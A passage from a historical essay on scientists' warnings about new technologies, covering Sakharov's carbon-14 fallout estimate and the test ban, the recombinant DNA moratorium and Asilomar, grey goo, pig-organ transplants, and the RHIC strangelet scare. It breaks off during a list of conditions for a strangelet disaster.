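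The test was secret until the fishing boat returned to port. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, then called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks, arguing that the Soviet Union would use a moratorium to catch up and then break it.

### Sakharov's estimate

Teller answered the protests by saying that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs, which would get almost all their energy from fusion and leave little fallout. In December 1957 the Soviet physicist Ovsei Leipunskii pointed out that even these bombs would produce radioactive carbon-14, because fusion releases neutrons that nitrogen in the air captures. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years and enters every living thing. Six months later Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out how many people the carbon-14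 would harm. He measured dose in roentgens; 100 roentgens are roughly one sievert, the modern unit.

1. **Neutrons.** A one-megaton fission explosion splits 60 kilograms of uranium or plutonium, with 1.5 spare neutrons per fission, or 2.25 × 10²⁶ in all. Sakharov found that a fusion bomb releases about as many for the same energy, so a "clean" bomb is no better in this respect.

2. **Decays in the body.** Cosmic rays already make carbon-14. They produce about 2.6 neutrons per second over each of the Earth's 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and this keeps natural carbon at 0.25 decays per second per gram. Dividing 0.25 by 2.6 × 5 × 10¹⁸ gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram of carbon for each atom of carbon-14 made. One megaton therefore causes 4.5 million decays in every gram of carbon, spread over thousands of years.

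3. **Dose.** Each decay deposits 8 × 10⁻⁸ ergs in tissue, and carbon makes up 18% of the body. Sakharov put the resulting dose at 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens.

4. **Harm per roentgen.** About 2% of babies had hereditary diseases, and he attributed 5% of these to natural radiation, at 10 roentgens over a lifetime. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 / 10, or 10⁻⁴ cases per roentgen. He tripled this to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and other effects.

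5. **Victims.** He assumed a future population of 30 billion. The product, 3 × 10¹⁰ × 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻⁴, is about 6,700 (he rounded to 6,600). Radioactive strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000 victims per megaton.

Sakharov estimated that all tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims. The true total was already about 95 megatons.

The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If so, a tiny dose to billions of people does as much harm as a large dose to a few, as long as the total is the same. Sakharov's argument for this was strongest for heredity, because a single ionisation can alter a gene. For cancer he reasoned by analogy with cancer-causing chemicals, whose effects add up, and he saw no reason for radiation to differ. But if the body repairs all the damage below some threshold dose, carbon-14 from the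 tests may harm nobody.

Among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, cancer rises in proportion to dose, but the risk below about 100 millisieverts is still uncertain, as *Mitochondrial Signaling Pathways Associated with DNA Damage Responses* notes. The carbon-14 dose from all atmospheric tests combined is less than 3 millisieverts per person, spread over many generations. Nobody will be able to distinguish the resulting cancers from all the others. Official bodies still assume that risk is proportional to dose when they make their estimates, and their figures can be used to check Sakharov's.

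| Carbon-14 only | Sakharov, 1958 | Later figures, from von Hippel |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per megaton (roentgens) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Cases per roentgen | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 to 20 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Victims per megaton | 6,600 | about 3,000 to 12,000 |

The later figures for dose and population come from a United Nations scientific committee, and the cancer risk comes from the US National Academies. Sakharov's result falls in the middle of the range because he overestimated the population and underestimated the cancer risk per unit of dose, and the two errors cancelled out. He was also wrong about the kind of harm, since he started from hereditary disease and decades of studies of the bomb survivors have found no inherited effects. About half of the cancers would be fatal at present survival rates. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains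 no carbon-14, has since diluted the bomb carbon and reduced the dose somewhat.

### The 1963 test ban

The chemist Linus Pauling made a similar estimate a few months after Sakharov, whose paper went unnoticed in the West. Pauling also gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. According to Earth Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*, he cited a 1958 speech by Willard Libby, a chemist who supported the tests and had dismissed bomb carbon as insignificant compared with the natural kind. Sakharov's paper had an answer to this sort of argument. The two world wars, he wrote, had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and that did not make war normal.

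These warnings did not stop the largest tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing late in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that the new tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev answered that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers set off bombs totaling 264 megatons. Sakharov had helped to design one Soviet bomb that released 50 megatons, and by his own estimate, carbon-14 from an explosion that size would harm about 330,000 people.

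In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. Von Hippel credits the agreement to worldwide protests over fallout and to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Sakharov had a more direct part. When talks on a complete ban stalled over inspections, he urged his government to accept one that left out underground tests, and this time it listened. President Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959. Such a ban also suited the American and Soviet governments because they could detect explosions in the air without inspectors and keep developing weapons underground. The scientists' warnings helped make fallout a political problem, but the missile crisis probably had more influence on when the governments acted.

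The evidence supports the warnings that fallout was dangerous. The Bravo test injured people directly, and the best official estimates of the wider toll are close to Sakharov's, though they assume that harm is proportional to dose and are not based on counted cases.

The treaty was a fitting response, but it came late. It ended most of the contamination with little military disadvantage. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively, adding 31 megatons. Each further year of testing at the 1961–62 pace would have added about 130 megatons and, on the later figures, between 0.4 and 1.6 million eventual victims. But the three signatories had already released 409 of the 440 megatons that all countries ever exploded in the atmosphere, most of it after Sakharov and Pauling had published their estimates.

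## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974–75 and the experiments that tested the fear

Unlike Sakharov and Pauling, who estimated the harm from tests that governments had already carried out, molecular biologists in 1974 tried to act before anyone was hurt. They had just learned to join DNA from different species, and they agreed to put off the most worrying experiments until they knew more about the danger. The pause lasted seven months and is the best-known case of scientists stopping their own work. It is also unusual because researchers later staged the feared accident as an experiment.

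### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg of Stanford University wanted to study how genes work in animal cells. Viruses carry their own genes into cells, so he planned to use a virus to carry in other genes. He chose simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus whose DNA forms a small ring. In 1971 his group prepared to join this ring to DNA from lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They had already added a few genes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to the lambda DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, was interested in whether *E. coli* would then copy the SV40 DNA.

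SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, while *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where the microbiologist Robert Pollack was teaching. On 28 June Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy.

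Berg at first found the objection absurd, as he recalls in Jacobsen (2026), *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*. He then asked other scientists and decided he could not promise there was no risk. He lectured on the work that summer in Erice, Sicily, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In the autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His group still joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube and published the result in 1972.

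For the experiment to give people cancer, four things would have had to happen in turn:

1. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA escape from the laboratory, most likely in the gut of someone who works there.
2. They survive among the bacteria already in the gut, or pass the DNA to others that do.
3. The viral DNA gets out of the bacteria and into human cells in working order.
4. It turns some of those cells cancerous.

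The chance of harm is found by multiplying the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If each were 1 in 100, the chance of harm would be 1 in 100 million. In 1971 nobody knew any of the four numbers, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Before the 1975 meeting, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, warned that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, are "self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025).

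Scientists had some evidence on the last step, because SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They found no known virus that had been shown to cause cancer in people, and data on several million people who had received the vaccine showed no change in cancer rates. These findings were reassuring about SV40 itself, but did not show what might happen if gut bacteria carried its genes.

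### The call to stop

Berg could cancel his own experiment, but a simpler method soon let many laboratories do similar ones. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. They used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* took up the combined plasmid.

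Boyer described this work in June 1973 at a conference in New Hampshire. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* published their letter that September. The academy turned to Berg. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that by then he was getting calls from scientists who had not thought about the danger and wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". Some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

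Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 and agreed to call for a pause. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins when they did not already have it, or would create new combinations of resistance.
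- **Type 2** would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to run experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. It described the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

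As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which studies the case as a possible precedent for AI safety, both report full compliance. There were no inspectors, but the field was small, many of its leading figures had signed the request, and it covered only some experiments for a limited time.

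### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, roughly 90 of them scientists from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Three working groups had drafted advice on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from animals and other complex organisms. Their members were experts in genes, but many were not experts in infectious disease. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the plasmid group who had experience with epidemic bacteria, its members admitted they had too little.

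The plasmid group wanted detailed controls, while most of the virus group thought that existing rules for tumour viruses were enough for nearly everything. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented in a one-page minority report, arguing that experiments with animal viruses should wait for bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The rest of the group largely accepted this view a day later.

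Brenner had been promoting the same idea, which he called biological containment. Sealed rooms and filters can fail when people make mistakes, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is less dangerous even if it escapes. Physical containment makes the first of the four steps less likely, and biological containment the second. A group of scientists who worked on the lambda virus stayed up that night to design a weakened version of it.

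On the third evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if someone fell ill. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told Michigan Public (2025) that he and his colleagues also warned the scientists that if they were not careful, outsiders who were less well informed and less sympathetic to research would step in. The organisers worked through the night on a statement and put it to the meeting in the morning. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had earlier helped persuade Berg to take the risk seriously.

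The statement replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorts experiments into four levels of risk. NIH adopted the scheme as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four matching levels of physical containment called P1 to P4.

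| Level | Main precautions | Example from the Asilomar statement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (P1) | Ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low (P2) | Safety cabinets for work that creates droplets; no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth | Frog DNA in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate (P3) | Air flows inward; gloves; weakened bacteria | DNA from tumour viruses or mammals |
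| High (P4) | Air locks, showers and sealed cabinets; bacteria confined to the laboratory | Antibiotic resistance added to the most virulent pathogens |

The scientists continued to defer some work, including copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also expected to revise the scale, because many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller or less likely than they thought.

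NIH added three levels of biological containment. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that scientists had kept in laboratories since the 1920s, with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2, researchers had to weaken K-12 further and show in laboratory tests that no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm this in animals or people. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes bacteria that needed nutrients rarely found outside the laboratory and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. Some later survived longer in the human gut than their designers had predicted.

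### Falmouth, 1977: could K-12 become dangerous?

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease joined molecular biologists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine the second step. They agreed that K-12 is harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. After half a century in laboratory dishes, K-12 competed poorly with the bacteria that normally live in the gut. A gut pathogen also needs several abilities at once, such as clinging to the gut wall and resisting the body's defences, so adding one or two genes at random is very unlikely to turn a harmless bacterium into a pathogen.

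Part of this argument was already available at Asilomar. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, presented evidence there that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group's report also included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to take them in.

Other reassuring evidence could only come from the research itself. At Asilomar, one working group feared that a random piece of animal DNA might make bacteria produce something toxic. In 1977, molecular biologists discovered that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that the cell has to cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes do not work if they are simply copied into *E. coli*. Talbot notes that recombinant DNA experiments helped scientists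 make this discovery.

The Falmouth conclusion still rested largely on expert judgement and concerned only one strain. It did not settle whether a harmless bacterium could deliver a tumour virus to an animal.

### The polyoma experiments: trying to cause the accident

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH tested directly whether bacteria could spread a tumour virus, and published the results in 1979. They used polyoma, a mouse virus closely related to SV40 that can also cause tumours. Very small amounts of polyoma infect mice, and the infection is easy to detect from antibodies in their blood, so the experiment had a good chance of revealing any spread by bacteria.

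Working under maximum containment, the researchers put the complete DNA of polyoma into *E. coli* K-12 using plasmids and lambda, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. They also injected mice with recombinant DNA and with lambda particles carrying the polyoma genes. This skipped the first two of the four steps, since the mice received large doses without any bacteria having to escape or compete.

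Polyoma's DNA, like SV40's, is a ring that must be cut open before it can join a plasmid. A single inserted copy cannot easily close up again to make a working virus. But a mouse cell can recombine two copies joined end to end and release a complete ring, so the team tested these double copies as a worse case.

The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the injected recombinant material did, but even the most infectious recombinants required at least ten million times as much material as polyoma itself to produce an infection, so carrying the tumour virus in *E. coli* had made it far less dangerous.

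Critics replied in *Nature* that December that the results were less reassuring than NIH claimed, because some recombinants had infected mice. This is a fair objection to any claim of zero risk, but it does little to support the fear of 1971, since mice already catch polyoma from one another and the recombinants were a much weaker source of infection. A more serious limitation is that the team tested only one family of viruses in one species of bacterium, so the result could not show that every recombinant DNA experiment was safe.

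### Loosening the rules

NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. It took that long mostly because officials published 136 pages of proposals and explanations, sent them to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. Just as important, it included a procedure for further changes, and NIH then revised the rules about every three months.

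In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. Distillations says the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that institutions with NIH funding still had to follow them. Those institutions must still follow the guidelines today, although the rules now restrict little of the work that worried people in 1974.

By 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that no hazard had been demonstrated. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that the fears of new microbes appear to have been "greatly overstated". The precautions cannot explain this record, because the feared harm did not appear after they were relaxed, or when the NIH team deliberately exposed mice to a tumour virus in bacteria. The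 evidence therefore does not bear out the fear of harm from accidental escape.

### Did the biologists overreact?

Watson opposed the moratorium even before there was evidence to settle the question. At Asilomar he called for an end to it, seven months after he had asked for it, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed. He heckled, saying that they could not even measure the risks. In 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and the moratorium a "silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of.

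Watson had been more cautious in 1973. At the first Asilomar meeting, a colleague from Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. Watson rejected this because the people who died might have no part in the research or its rewards.

Berg's defence was that he and his colleagues had no data at the time. This is only partly right, because they had some data on K-12, and more bacteriologists on the committee might have reassured them sooner. The microbiologist Bernard Davis also argued that natural selection would work against the new organisms, since foreign genes would usually be a burden outside the laboratory. But nobody could use such general arguments to estimate the chance that a bacterium would deliver a working tumour virus, and nobody had done the polyoma tests. Watson complained that the risks could not be measured, but this was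 a reason to try to measure them and did not show that they were small.

The pause was justified because it delayed little research. It ran from 26 July 1974 to 27 February 1975 and covered two types of experiment, while most other work with DNA continued. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the letter, put aside some of his research on polio. The rules that followed caused longer delays. Work with tumour viruses or mammalian DNA had to wait for weakened bacteria or space in one of the few high-containment laboratories, and NIH did not substantially relax the requirements until the end of 1978. Those experiments could have been delayed by more than four years in total, although many groups found ways to work within the rules.

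The effect on medicine was probably much smaller. Researchers got bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, before NIH relaxed the rules. Even if the pause delayed human insulin by the full seven months it lasted, people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

The evidence that the pause won public trust is mixed. According to Grace, Berg believed that scientists gained credit by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. But at first the publicity frightened people. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, initially for three months. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Berg spent so much time opposing new restrictions that he told a senator the whole exercise had become "nightmarish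 and disastrous".

The Cambridge case ended better than he feared. The council appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977.

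The clearest gain was a set of rules that NIH could change quickly. None of the bills in Congress passed, so when the evidence improved, NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking legislators to amend a law. Laboratories also became safer in general. Many molecular biologists had come from physics or chemistry and had little training with microbes, and some still drew virus cultures into cotton-plugged pipettes by mouth. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church consider better laboratory safety one of the most important results of Asilomar.

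Testing was the weakest part of the response. The 1974 letter called for experiments to measure the hazard, but the polyoma results came out almost five years later, and NIH did not adopt a full plan for assessing the risks until September 1979. A few secure laboratories could have started much sooner, while everyone else waited or worked under the interim rules. Earlier results would have shortened the period of strict containment without requiring anyone to guess at the risk.

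Even so, the response to the fear of accidental escape was fitting. The pause was short and narrow, and NIH relaxed the precautions that followed as the evidence came in. The 1976 controls were stricter than the hazard required and stayed in force too long after Falmouth, but they did not stop the field or keep it from producing useful drugs.

### Patents and the limits of the agenda

Around the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, historians paid more attention to what the organisers had left off the agenda. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, not the particular rules they wrote. If so, the organisers' choice of questions matters. They concentrated on accidents in research laboratories and excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

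Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, had objected at the time in an open letter to the meeting. The group said that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it.

They also said little about money. Researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended, but most participants did not know that Stanford and the University of California had sought a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company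 Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980.

There is no sign that the patent weakened the safety rules. Boyer and Cohen had signed the call for a pause, and Cohen openly voted against the final statement. But the omission left a gap, because the NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took federal money. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal procedure for voluntary compliance. This arrangement was adequate because the hazard proved negligible. If the danger had been real, public safety would have depended on firms accepting costly limits that nobody could enforce.

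### Biological weapons

The omission of weapons was more serious. Grace notes that one of the working groups had warned about military uses in its report and recommended an international treaty to ban them. The meeting did not take up this insider alarm about deliberate misuse. Berg later said, "We didn't discuss biological warfare." Baltimore explained that they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to a treaty against such weapons.

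The treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force a month after Asilomar. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. At the end of the meeting, a spokesman for the delegation told the other scientists that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

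Naivety may not be the whole explanation. The historian Susan Wright says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted the meeting to support an earlier decision that NIH would write voluntary safety rules, and larger political questions would have got in the way. She is quoted in *spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on pathogen research. Both explanations could be true, because trusting the treaty gave scientists a reason to leave out a subject that could have wrecked their agreement.

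Soviet scientists did use the new methods to design weapons. Jacobsen describes how Sergei Popov, who worked for the programme, spent six months in 1980 at a Cambridge laboratory, where hosts who knew nothing of his purpose taught him to synthesise DNA. His team later engineered a microbe that caused one disease and then a second, unrelated one. At a secret meeting in 1989, Popov reported that rabbits infected with it had fallen ill as expected and that several had then become paralysed. Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy chief, recalled that everyone in the room understood they had a new class of weapon.

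It is less clear how much recombinant DNA added to the danger. Alibek says the programme also stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, which could kill without genetic modification. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that concern about engineered microbes had probably distracted people from natural ones. Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented biological attack by one state on another in the fifty years since the convention came into force.

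The verdict on the hazard of deliberate misuse is still open, as it is for the hydrogen bomb. A government built the kind of weapon the working group had warned about, but no one is known to have used one against people. The danger has not passed, because the methods are now much cheaper and more widely known than in 1975.

The response was too weak. The scientists could have told their governments that a ban without inspections was a poor safeguard against a technique any good laboratory could learn. They had the attention of the press and NIH, and one of their own working groups had already written the warning. A discussion at Asilomar still would not have stopped Biopreparat, which already existed, and the Soviet delegates would hardly have admitted to it. About 300 people met at Asilomar for the anniversary in 2025, and the organisers made biological weapons one of the five main themes.

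## Self-replicating machines, pig organs and particle colliders, from 1986

Before the Asilomar meeting, Sydney Brenner had warned that accidents with engineered bacteria would be self-replicating. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an American engineer, gave a similar warning about machines that nobody had built. In 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and his colleagues asked for a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people, because the organs might carry a virus. In 1999 there was a scare that Brookhaven's new collider might destroy the Earth. Researchers could not safely stage these accidents the way the NIH team had with its mouse virus, so they had to judge the danger in other ways.

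### Drexler's replicators

Drexler wanted to manufacture things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined assemblers, programmable machines of molecular size that could build almost anything. A single assembler would take far too long to make an object big enough to see, so it would first build copies of itself. If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy does the same, there would be about 69 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of material first.

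Self-replicating machines in a sealed tank would soon run out of raw material. The danger was machines that could copy themselves from whatever they found outdoors. Living cells already do this without consuming the planet, but Drexler thought machines could outdo them. In a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, he wrote that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

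The fear reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, answered in *Scientific American* the next year that assemblers were physically impossible. C&EN, the American Chemical Society's news magazine, lists his two objections as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. An assembler would have to control every atom around the point where a bond forms, but fingers made of atoms are too thick to fit in that space. Atoms would also bond to the fingers instead of coming off in the right place.

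Drexler replied in an open letter, available from the Foresight Institute, that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. Enzymes have none, and neither do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells. Both hold molecules in the right position for ordinary chemical reactions to occur. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals.

Drexler was right that molecular machines can build things without fingers, as ribosomes do. But a ribosome makes only one class of molecule, from parts that the cell prepares for it, which is much easier than building almost anything from whatever materials are nearby. Both men also had something to protect, since Drexler was defending his life's work and, according to the Foresight Institute, Smalley feared for government funding of nanotechnology.

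In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix gave a better answer to the fear, one that holds even if assemblers are possible. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, they argued that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Tiny devices fixed inside a factory could each do one job and pass the part along. Such a factory could build a second factory, so capacity could still double, but it could not move about or sustain itself on natural materials. Grey goo would require somebody to deliberately design a machine with all these extra abilities, which would be very difficult and bring little gain. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on building one, but they were more worried about weapons that ordinary molecular factories might make.

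The fear that work on useful products would accidentally create a runaway replicator has not proved correct. Nanotechnology research has continued for four decades without special restrictions and has produced nothing like one, and Drexler gave up the idea that manufacturing would require replicators. Nobody has tested whether a replicator built on purpose could spread, and Drexler still held in 2004 that the laws of physics allow it. The response to the warning was appropriate because it consisted of argument and a safer design and stopped no research.

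### The call for a moratorium on pig organs

There are never enough human organs for transplant, and pig organs are about the right size. Breeders can keep pigs free of most infections, but every pig carries the genes of certain retroviruses in its DNA. Retroviruses, such as HIV, copy their genes into the cells they infect. In 1997 Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss in London reported that pig retroviruses could infect human cells in a laboratory dish.

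A transplant would give such a virus an unusual opportunity to infect a person, because the organ stays in the body for years and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system. Bach, a professor of surgery at Harvard, feared that an animal virus could mutate in a recipient and then spread to other people, according to Fresh Air's *Fritz H Bach*. The Pharma Letter's *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998) reports that he worked on animal transplants himself and advised the drug company Novartis.

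Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, called for a moratorium on all transplants from animals to people. They based their argument on consent as much as biology. Seachrist, who covered the debate for the trade publication BioWorld, reports a comparison with vaccination, which protects the population at a small risk to the individual. An animal transplant may help the patient but put the population at risk, and the patient cannot consent for everyone else. Bach's group therefore wanted a public debate before any transplants resumed, and a national body to regulate them if they did.

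Other researchers acknowledged the risk but opposed a moratorium. "I agree with everything in the Bach paper except the conclusion," said Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute, who thought a public discussion did not require one. *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium* (Sachs, Colvin and colleagues, 1998) also opposed a moratorium. American regulators took a similar course. They had halted trials of pig tissue in October 1997 until companies could test patients for the virus, and then let trials resume one at a time. Later guidelines called for screening the animals, storing blood samples and monitoring patients for life.

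In 1999, Khazal Paradis and colleagues published the first large check in *Science*, a study of 160 patients who had been treated with living pig tissue up to twelve years earlier. They found no sign of infection with the retrovirus, although pig cells had persisted in 23 patients, in some for more than eight years. This was good evidence about brief or small exposures, but none of the patients was living with a whole pig organ, and many had only had their blood passed through one outside the body.

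Transplants of whole pig organs were also delayed because the human immune system destroys them. Gene editing eventually made the organs last longer. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett a heart from a gene-edited pig. He died two months later, and his doctors found a different pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, that screening of the donor animal had missed. The virus may have contributed to the heart's failure, but the doctors found no evidence that it had infected Bennett's own cells or anyone else, so the case did not confirm Bach's fear.

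In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed United Therapeutics and eGenesis to begin formal trials of pig kidney transplants. Surgeons carried out the first transplant in the United Therapeutics trial late that year. The trial can include up to 50 patients, so most of its transplants fall in 2026 or later. eGenesis uses gene editing to disable the retroviruses in its pigs, whereas United Therapeutics' pigs still carry them, so if patients in both trials stay free of infection, the editing cannot be the explanation.

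The risk is still uncertain. No pig virus is known to have spread from a transplant patient to another person, but very few people have lived with a whole pig organ, and fewer still for long. The response fits what doctors have learned so far. Monitoring patients produced the reassuring evidence, which a complete moratorium would have delayed, and Bennett's infection is a reason to improve screening.

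### How a strangelet could convert the Earth

The third fear should be counted separately because outsiders raised it and insiders checked it. Brookhaven National Laboratory had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) suggests that the alarm began on the letters page of *Scientific American* that July. Walter Wagner had written in about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied by raising another possibility, the strangelet, which he compared to a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how questions about the collider's safety then spread through the media.

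Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Quarks of the same kind cannot share a state, so each one added to a lump must take a higher-energy state. A third kind, the strange quark, would add new low-energy states, but strange quarks are heavier and so take more energy to make. Physicists cannot yet calculate which effect is larger. If strange matter is the more stable form, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter.

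Whether it would do so depends on its electric charge. Electrons would surround a positive strangelet and shield it, as they do an ordinary nucleus. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the cycle. Dar and colleagues describe the end state as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

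Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the report that Brookhaven's director had requested, listed four conditions that would all have to hold:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk. Searches had found none anywhere.
2. Very small lumps survive long enough to matter. Theory suggests that surface effects make small lumps unstable.
3. A collision can produce such a lump. Strangelets are cold and dense while collisions are extremely hot, so this would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.
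4. The stable form has a negative charge. A positive charge is much more likely.

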